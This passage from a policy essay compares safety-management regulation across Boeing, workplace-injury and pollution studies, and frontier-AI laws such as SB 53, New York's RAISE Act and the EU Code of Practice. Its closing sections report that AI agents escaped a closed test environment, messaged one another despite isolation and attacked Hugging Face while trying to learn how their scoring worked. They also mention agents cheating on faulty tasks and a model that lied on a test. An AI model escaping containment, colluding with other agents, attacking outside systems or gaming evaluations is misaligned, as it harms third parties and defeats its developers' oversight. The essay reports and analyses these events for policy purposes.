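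There is also no public sign of the independent culture review that the NTSB recommended. The NTSB had planned to survey Boeing's workforce itself, starting on 1 October 2024, but Boeing's machinists went on strike about two weeks before that date and stayed out for seven weeks. The NTSB then decided that answers collected so long after September 2023 would not show what the factory had been like at that time. It concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture, including whether there had been undue pressure on the production line. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* therefore recommends that the FAA convene an independent panel and use the panel's findings to improve the mandatory system.

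In July the FAA (2026) announced that it would itself closely observe and assess Boeing's safety management system and safety culture. Its inspections and audits also continue to cover critical assembly work, trends in production quality, and whether aircraft match their approved designs. Its inspectors are in the factory all year, an advantage over an outside panel. But the FAA had previously got its oversight of Boeing wrong, and according to a statement at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, the expert panel had already doubted the agency's ability to oversee Boeing's safety management system.

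In the same announcement, the FAA returned the last stage of certification to Boeing. Since September 2025, the company and the FAA had issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the FAA found comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, so it let Boeing issue them all from 20 July 2026. The comparison was sensible because both were certifying aircraft from the same factories over the same period. It shows that Boeing's staff did about as well as the FAA's at the final stage, but checks at that stage had failed to detect the missing bolts in 2023.

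In November the inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, partly because of the door-plug accident. The audit will cover American and foreign suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). The inspector general had last audited the FAA's oversight of suppliers in 2008.

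Boeing is trying to raise 737 MAX production from 42 aircraft a month to 47, more slowly than it had planned, and is cutting about 2,500 jobs from its commercial division. The day after the company announced the cuts, its safety chief, Don Ruhmann, told a conference in Montreal that managers who rely only on dashboards and reports can become disconnected from the factory. Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026) quotes him as saying that people will keep reporting if they feel heard, respected "and also protected, and I emphasize protected". Workers who don't yet know whether they will lose their jobs may doubt that they are protected. Boeing could also lose more of its experienced staff in the cuts, and once Part 5 applies in full, it will have to look for the hazards that such a change creates.

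## Mandates whose effects were measured

BP, MMA and Boeing all had safety management systems that failed, but investigators studied these companies because something had gone wrong. Their cases can't show what such a system does at an average company. Few studies have made the wider comparisons that could show this, and nearly all of those measured ordinary injuries or pollution, not disasters.

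### Why disasters are hard to count

Suppose a state makes its 500 ammonia depots run safety management systems, while 500 similar depots in the next state have no such duty. Without the law, each depot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal leak each year, and the law halves that chance. If a study follows all the depots for five years, the expected numbers of fatal leaks are

without the law: 500 × 5 × 0.001 = 2.5

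with the law: 500 × 5 × 0.0005 = 1.25

The depots under the law would, by chance, have at least as many fatal leaks as the others about 35 percent of the time, so a law that halves the risk could easily look useless. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the researchers would need about 70 fatal leaks in the two states together, which would take around 90 years.

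Researchers therefore count more common events. At a Harvard conference, Paul Kleindorfer presented an analysis of nearly 2,000 chemical accidents at more than 15,000 facilities. Few of those accidents can have been on the scale of Texas City. Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that he found economic conditions, regulation and the surrounding community all affected accident and injury rates.

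His results also show why simply comparing companies with and without safety management systems can mislead. A company that chooses to set one up may already be richer, more closely watched or more careful than its competitors, so it might have had fewer accidents anyway. Statisticians call this selection bias. A mandate reduces the problem because companies don't choose whether it covers them, but legislators still decide whether their state has the law, and inspectors usually choose which companies to visit.

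Injury counts are also unreliable because they include only the injuries that somebody reports. Suppose a company has 100 injuries a year and its workers report 60 of them. A new safety management system cuts injuries to 80, and workers now trust managers enough to report 80 percent of them. The recorded number rises from 60 to 64, although injuries fell by a fifth. A company that scared its workers out of reporting would record fewer injuries and seem to have done better.

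### California's injury prevention programmes

Since July 1991, nearly every employer in California has needed a written programme for preventing injuries and illnesses. The employer must name the people responsible, look for hazards and correct them, investigate injuries and train its workers. The duty covers offices as well as factories. The legislature reduced the paperwork for businesses with fewer than 20 employees after they complained about the cost.

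The research organisation RAND did the first evaluation about twenty years later. In a draft of *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2011) first looked for a statewide effect and found none. California's workplace death rate fell less after 1992 than the rate in the rest of the country, but the researchers gave this comparison little weight because too many other things affect a state's injury and death rates.

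They then examined workplaces that Cal/OSHA, the state's safety agency, had inspected. Inspectors have to check the programme on almost every visit, and about a quarter of inspections find a violation. The researchers separated employers that only lacked a written programme from those that had failed to take a specific step, such as training workers or investigating accidents. They asked whether each group had a worse injury record before the inspection, and whether its record improved afterwards.

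| Violation inspectors found | Record before the inspection | Injury rate after the inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No written programme | Better than at employers with no violation of the duty | No effect found |
| Failure to train, investigate or carry out another specific part | Worse than at employers with no violation of the duty | Down 22 percent in the following year, where no accident had prompted the inspection |

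In the first row, employers without a written document did, if anything, better than those that complied fully, so the result doesn't support the idea that writing one makes a workplace safer. Inspectors mostly found this violation, the lack of a document, on first visits to small non-union workplaces, and some of those owners may have run a safe workplace without writing down how.

The results in the second row are more encouraging. Employers that violated a specific requirement had more injuries to begin with, which suggests that the requirements matter for safety. When inspectors cited an employer for poor training, the injury rate fell 44 percent. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers tested several requirements separately and the largest of several estimates is usually inflated by chance. Their overall estimate for the specific requirements was a 26 percent reduction,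 or about one fewer injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees. The study's lead author, John Mendeloff, called the safety effects "real, but not very large", according to Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012).

There are reasons to be cautious about even the 26 percent. Inspectors often visit an employer after an unusually bad spell, when its record would tend to improve anyway. The study reduced this problem by leaving out injuries from the year of the inspection and by analysing inspections that followed an accident separately from the rest. The improvement appeared in both groups, which makes the result more credible. But it appeared in only one set of data, which covered mostly manufacturers with at least 40 employees. A second set, based on injury reports to the state's compensation system, showed no effect,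 although many reports were missing because employers faced no penalty for failing to send them. The study also left out construction and farming, two of the most dangerous industries.

The researchers also could not check whether employers recorded injuries honestly. An employer recently faulted for its accident investigations could respond by investigating better or by recording fewer accidents.

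If the improvement was real, it involved too few workplaces to show up in the state's figures. Cal/OSHA inspected 8,000 to 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year and found violations of the specific requirements in about 5 percent of inspections, or 400 to 500 workplaces a year. The law may also have made uninspected workplaces safer, but this study could not detect that because nobody knew which of them were complying.

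Agency leaders told the researchers that inspectors often asked only whether an employer had a written programme. Penalties were also small, averaging $125 according to a headline in the trade magazine ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2?* (2012). Employers who had never been inspected were as likely to lack a written programme in 2007 as in 1993. Employers that inspectors had already caught were much less likely to have another violation, so enforcement worked on the employers it reached.

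Mendeloff and colleagues suggested that inspectors keep looking for specific hazards, such as unguarded machines, but then ask the manager how the company's programme had allowed them. They noted that British inspectors do something similar with employers' risk assessments. Asking this would make it harder for an employer with a dangerous workshop to pass an inspection because its programme looks good on paper. It would also lengthen each visit, so the same number of inspectors would visit fewer workplaces.

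The findings mattered outside California because OSHA had made a similar national rule its top priority under President Obama, though it had not issued one when he left office.

### State laws on planning to reduce pollution

Some of the best evidence on management-based regulation comes from pollution, where plants report a measurable result every year. In the 1990s, laws in 14 states required factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. The Massachusetts law does not require a factory to carry out its plan.

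Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at plants in these states with changes elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to cut pollution at the source, for example by using less of a chemical. Coglianese and Nash report that these plants reduced toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants without a planning duty.

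The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded. Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning would predict this, since a law that requires only planning gives a firm no reason to make expensive changes once it has made the ones that save money. Plants elsewhere may also have caught up as the same techniques spread through their industries.

Selection bias is a concern because whatever led a state to adopt one of these laws may also have led its plants to use fewer toxic chemicals. Massachusetts acted after residents of Woburn blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. Industry negotiated the planning law with campaigners to avoid outright bans on chemicals (Coglianese and Nash 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). Factory managers in Massachusetts around 1990 therefore had good reasons to use fewer toxic chemicals even without a planning law.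 Comparing each plant with its own past controls for lasting differences between states, but not for a rise in public pressure at about the same time as the law.

The plants also report these figures themselves, to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. Bennear examined whether plants under the laws reported fewer chemicals, which could have lowered their totals without any real improvement. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring can also raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

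Ramirez Harrington's *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies* supports part of Bennear's finding. Ramirez Harrington followed plants owned by large American companies in the S&P 500 from 1991 to 2001 and found that plants in states with mandatory planning carried out more pollution prevention activities. A count of activities is weaker evidence than a fall in pollution, though, because a plant can do many small projects that achieve little.

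Even a real reduction in pounds is an imperfect measure of safety, because a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a carcinogen. Pollution also differs from the risks that most safety management systems address. A plant releases chemicals every day, often wasting money, and its managers can see the amount fall. Managers of the ammonia depot can't track progress this way when the risk is a leak that has never happened.

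### Which companies kept their promises

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines what makes companies follow through on promises to police themselves. The EPA offers lower penalties to companies that find, disclose and correct their own environmental violations, and in return they commit to policing themselves. Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act to see whether those that made this commitment went on to comply better.

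Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of compliance.

The results on surveillance and threats can both be true, because a manager who expects regular inspections has a continuing reason to keep the system working, while one who signs a commitment to escape a particular penalty gets what they wanted as soon as they sign. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly thought that persuasion works best when the threat of punishment stays in the background.

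Regulators did not assign the threats at random, however. They are more likely to threaten a facility they distrust, and such a facility may be less willing or able to improve. Short and Toffel could account for a facility's recorded violations, but not for everything an inspector knew about its managers. The companies had also volunteered for the programme, whereas a mandate covers every company and always involves some threat. The finding about poor compliers probably applies best to mandates, since a company that has ignored specific rules has little reason to be more serious about a general duty to manage itself.

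### What ordinary inspections achieve

Enforcing a safety management mandate costs money that an agency could spend on ordinary inspections instead. The best measurement of what ordinary inspections achieve is *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012). It compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that Cal/OSHA had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

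The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the others, and the cost of their injuries was 26 percent lower. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

Inspectors normally go where there has been an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they visit differ from those they don't. This weakens most of the other studies here, but random selection removes the difference on average. Under-reporting could still affect the results, because the injury figures came from compensation claims, and an employer might handle claims differently just after an inspection. The large fall in cost is some reassurance, since expensive injuries are harder to hide than minor ones.

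The two Californian studies measured different groups of workplaces, so their figures don't show that enforcing the programme requirement (26 percent) works almost three times as well as an ordinary inspection (9.4 percent). Levine and his colleagues averaged over every workplace inspected, including those where inspectors found nothing wrong, while RAND's figure applies only to the small group with a specific failing, which had more room to improve. Cal/OSHA inspectors also check the prevention programme on nearly every visit, so some of the 9.4 percent may be due to the mandate. Nobody has separated the mandate's effect from that of the rest of the inspection.

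An agency could separate them by extending the lottery. It could randomly choose half of the selected workplaces for an in-depth examination of the management system, and have inspectors check the other half only for physical hazards. The difference in later injuries would show what the extra work achieved, which most regulators now settle by judgement. It would not show the effect on disasters.

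### Voluntary programmes and reviews of the evidence

Evaluations of voluntary programmes are more common, and their results can depend heavily on which firms are compared. Pennsylvania gives employers a 5 percent discount on injury insurance if they have a certified safety committee of managers and workers. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found that injury rates did not fall more at participating firms than at others. Among participants, rates fell more at firms that complied well with the programme's requirements than at firms that complied poorly. Liu and colleagues thought that the programme probably prevents injuries where firms carry it out, but that too few did so to produce an overall effect.

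That may be right, and it would fit the RAND results. But a firm that runs its committee properly is probably well managed in other ways, so its results may not be due to the committee. Comparing good participants with bad ones brings back the selection bias that the comparison with non-participants was partly meant to remove.

*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, a newer evaluation conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic, reports a weak and inconsistent association between enrolling and having fewer injuries. Firms that completed their action plans had up to 14 percent fewer injuries that kept someone off work, not counting COVID-19 cases. Some of that drop may have come from how firms handled claims, a possibility that an earlier evaluation in Alberta had also raised. For example, if a company gives a worker with a broken wrist a desk job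 for a month, the injury no longer counts as lost time.

The baseline used to measure a programme's effect can matter as much as the comparison group. In 1998 the EPA and the metal finishing industry began a programme that set goals for reducing pollution, and around 300 firms joined. These firms had made large reductions since 1992, but Jason Scott Johnston's study, which Coglianese and Nash summarise, found that many of the reductions came before the programme began and that its own effect was limited at best.

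Participants at the same conference also heard about a kind of private mandate, in which customers require factories to have environmental management systems. Richard Andrews and his collaborators surveyed 3,200 factories, some of which had set up systems for this reason. Managers at these factories reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks than managers at factories with no such requirement and no system. The two groups did not differ significantly in other areas. Because customers required the systems, it is less likely that only the most motivated factories had them, but the managers were assessing their own factories' performance.

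Lynda Robson and colleagues (2007) reviewed studies of both mandatory and voluntary systems in *The effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, a systematic review that judged the quality of the research by fixed criteria. They found 23 relevant articles, but only 13 were good enough to use and only one was of high quality. Most of the results were favourable, but the reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak and too varied to recommend either for or against such systems. Their caution seems right, because companies with successful programmes are easier to find and more willing to take part in this kind of research.

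*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a more recent and much broader review, covers everything from training to inspections. It found the strongest effects for engineering controls, especially those that work without workers having to decide to use them, such as a breakaway coupling at the ammonia depot. Enforcement had smaller but fairly consistent effects. The finding does not count against management systems, because they can lead a company to install such controls. It does suggest that evaluators should record what equipment a company changed as well as how many injuries it reported.

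## AI safety laws in California, New York and the European Union

Since January 2026, California has required the biggest AI developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. New York has passed a very similar law, and the European Union imposes similar but more detailed duties. All three mainly regulate how a developer manages risk and let it choose most of the precautions itself.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it would have barred developers from using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee them. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted any solution to rest on evidence about how AI was developing. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which relies mostly on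 disclosure. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the tech industry lobbied them.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

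The law covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A chatbot that harmed many people one at a time would fall outside this definition.

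A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerously capable, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. A similar law would require the ammonia depot's operator to explain how it decides whether the risk of a leak is serious, but would let the operator set the threshold for serious risk.

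The other main duties have deadlines:

| Duty | Who | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments | By the time of release |
| Publish a material change to the framework, with reasons | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
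| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Developers send the incident reports and internal-use summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most incidents are reportable only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), for example, is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state will therefore receive few reports of near misses, although these provide much of the information used to improve a safety management system.

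SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a violation or a serious danger. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

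A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to file a required report or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty.

### What SB 53 leaves out of Braithwaite's model

The law has the two central features of enforced self-regulation, which are that the company writes its own rules and the state can punish it for breaking them. Publication also lets outsiders criticise the rules, but only after the company has adopted them, and the company can redact trade secrets and security details.

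But the legislature set no minimum level of safety that a framework must meet. No official approves the framework, and no agency routinely audits whether the company follows it. The company must describe its internal governance, but it doesn't need an independent compliance group. Employees may report a violation but don't have to, whereas Braithwaite's compliance director would be required to report it.

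A developer can also rewrite its rules without permission. It could apparently drop a commitment on the day it releases a model, then publish the change and the reasons for it up to 30 days later. Under Braithwaite's model, the old rule would bind the company until an official approved the new one.

The internal-use summaries give the state information that the public doesn't get. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to keep them secure, but does not require it to judge whether the assessments behind them are sound. From January 2027, the office must also publish a yearly report on incidents, without naming the companies.

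### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

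New York's amended RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. Like California, New York does not require an official to approve a framework before the developer uses it.

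New York's law differs most from California's in creating an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules as well as enforce the law. The attorney general can also enforce some of the duties, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience of examining how companies manage risk than California's emergency services agency does. If the new office uses its powers to ask developers for evidence that their precautions work, New York could oversee them much more closely than California does, even though the two states' frameworks are nearly identical.

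### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in detail how developers can meet the Act's requirement. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Britain's approved codes of practice on workplace safety have a similar role. OpenAI says in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* that it contributed to the EU Code and endorsed it.

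The Code's safety and security chapter requires a developer to write a framework, give a copy to the European Commission's AI Office, and send the office a report on each covered model by the model's release. The office therefore sees more than California's officials do, but the developer doesn't need its approval of the framework or the report before releasing the model.

Three parts of the chapter go well beyond SB 53:

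- *Responsibility.* The developer must decide who oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who monitors that work and who gives the board assurance that the process is adequate. The assurance role resembles Braithwaite's compliance group, except that it reports to the board and has no duty to tell the state if the board ignores it.
- *External evaluation.* Qualified independent evaluators must test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none.
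- *"Healthy risk culture".* The developer must promote one. The Code lists signs of it, such as whether staff can challenge decisions, whether anonymous surveys show that they feel able to raise concerns, and whether managers act on reports.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework modelled on the chapter, with sections on external evaluators and on responsibility for risk.

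The culture measure poses the same difficulty that the FAA had with airlines. An official can check that a developer ran a survey, but would find it much harder to show that the culture is unhealthy. The measure on external evaluators is easier to enforce because it requires a test by someone outside the company. That test is still not an effectiveness audit of the whole management system, since even a good test of a model may reveal little about whether managers act on the results.

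OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes the public summary of what the company does under the Code, shows how these measures can look in practice. It makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU. It says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts, and its section on responsibility doesn't mention risk culture. The version OpenAI gives to the AI Office may contain more, but outsiders can't check that.

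These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, a date also given in Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework*. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and, if necessary, order a model off the market. On paper, these powers are much closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid than California's single penalty is. As of early December, the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine under them.

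### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, on 5 February 2026. Within days, the Midas Project, an advocacy group, alleged that the release broke SB 53, which had been in force for about five weeks. The group said OpenAI had left out safeguards that the company's own rules required.

The rules were in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. A table in the framework describes each capability's risk in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards include protection against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment". The safeguards column contains no other condition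 for this protection.

The risk column beside it does contain a condition. OpenAI warns there that a model able to get around the company's controls could undermine its other precautions "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both capabilities, and it did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

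This reading has some support. The misalignment safeguards appear in the cybersecurity row but not in the row for biological weapons, presumably because of the risk described in the cybersecurity row. But a second table in the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High capability. If the safeguards in the cybersecurity row applied only to models with both, listing them separately would have added little.

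Ten months before the dispute, an outside reader concluded in a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. This favours the Midas Project's reading, though "probably" suggests that the text was not completely clear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, however, called the wording unambiguous in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and said he had seen no credible argument that OpenAI had complied.

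Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it admitted it had no robust test for this. It relied instead on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. It had been more cautious about cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out. Mowshowitz argued that it should have applied the same standard to autonomy.

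The system card also reports that US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. That doesn't prove the model could carry out a whole attack without direction, but it makes the lack of a proper test harder to excuse.

OpenAI monitored how its staff used the model, but it reviewed the activity afterwards instead of blocking harmful actions as they happened. It conceded that this monitoring would not meet the standard for a misalignment safeguards report, so the dispute was mostly about whether the requirement applied.

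OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public decision on the complaint by early December. The state did sue OpenAI in November over cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*).

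Braithwaite expected a rule written for one company to be less open to dispute than a general law. But in his model, an official would have read the draft and could have asked whether the safeguards depended on autonomy. In this case, only OpenAI knew what it had meant, and it explained this to the public when it released the model that the rule might have constrained. SB 53 has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it does not cover a failure to follow the framework. A court would probably still have to decide what OpenAI's wording required.

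California could discourage such disputes by interpreting an ambiguous commitment against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. But without a minimum standard, companies might respond by promising less.

A similar dispute arose in July, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who thought the models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed with the critics but acknowledged that the definition of the level left room for doubt. It refers to unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were serious enough.

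### One framework for the law and another for the company

It is also unclear whether the *Preparedness Framework* was legally binding when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under SB 53. It kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A breach of the *Preparedness Framework* could bring a penalty if that document served as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February. If another document did, the complaint would need a different legal basis, such as a misleading statement.

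The highest level of cyber risk in the newer document has almost the same definition as the Critical level in the *Preparedness Framework*, but OpenAI does not promise there to halt development. It says instead that it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. This commitment leaves out much of what could go wrong while a company is training or testing a model.

Anthropic also has two frameworks. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company published a separate compliance document shortly before SB 53 took effect and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. Gallagher describes the compliance document as vague and much less detailed than the policy. In February, Anthropic also dropped the voluntary policy's central promise, to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.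 This is a critic's account, since Gallagher draws on research by the Midas Project, which also made the complaint against OpenAI.

A company may have a legitimate reason for keeping two documents, such as wanting to experiment with ambitious safety rules without risking a penalty each time one proves unworkable. OpenAI says its voluntary framework sometimes goes further than the law requires. But with two documents, the state can directly enforce only the weaker promises, and compliance with SB 53 becomes a poor measure of how careful a developer is.

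### Disclosure and verification

Supporters of SB 53 think disclosure is a sensible first step. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently to protect the public. A law could require fuller and more consistent reporting without deciding which precautions work. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues, in Gallagher's summary, that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Coglianese and Lazer make a similar case for management rules.

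The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint gives this argument some support. The Midas Project could make its case by comparing two documents OpenAI had published, without an inspector or a leak. MMA's failure to test its hand brakes properly was much harder for outsiders to see. Disclosure works less well when nobody records the relevant facts, as with the missing bolts at Boeing.

Critics reply that publishing a promise doesn't show whether the company keeps it. Gallagher identifies three gaps in the laws: they set few minimum standards, provide no independent verification and do not stop companies from weakening their commitments. Audits alone would not be enough. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its legal framework, but Gallagher thinks the company designed that framework to be easy to follow, and following it might not reduce the risk.

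The article also gives an example from before SB 53 took effect, involving xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. The example shows that even a numerical limit can lead to a dispute about which models it covers.

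The size of the penalties matters too. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. A company of that size earns

$20 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $2.3 million an hour

so the maximum Californian penalty for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine would be about $600 million. Mowshowitz wrote that avoiding a few million dollars in fines would not be worth delaying GPT-5.3-Codex by even a day. He also objected that SB 53 punishes OpenAI for having made good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A lawsuit might still cost a company more than the fine, through bad publicity and the documents it would have to hand over.

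There is little systematic research on whether the frameworks are any good. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework's wording requires of OpenAI and what it only encourages or permits. They concluded that it does not guarantee any risk mitigation practices. The framework lends this some support by letting OpenAI's leadership reject its safety advisers' recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee. But the study analysed the text, and a company can be more careful than its rules require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Gallagher cites, found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025 and that their effectiveness remained uncertain. No one seems to have published a systematic comparison of developers' frameworks with the requirements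 of the three laws.

OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that in August the company asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as break-ins to computer systems, and to strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules might be necessary but would burden smaller competitors. The proposal would require a specific precaution at the stage when the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards were in dispute, though it would not require an official to approve developers' frameworks.

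That same month, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A company can evidently make a costly change under rules it wrote itself, but OpenAI did so only after its models had broken into outside systems.

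## OpenAI's escaped agents and California's lawsuit

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could attack computer systems. Hundreds of them escaped the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking its own safety policies. The lawsuit is an early test of whether a state can hold an AI developer to rules the developer wrote for itself.

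### Who noticed the attack

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking and relied on the closed environment to keep the agents off the internet.

METR sent three researchers to study what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked.

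OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the company had detected irregular activity as early as May.

### What the state alleges

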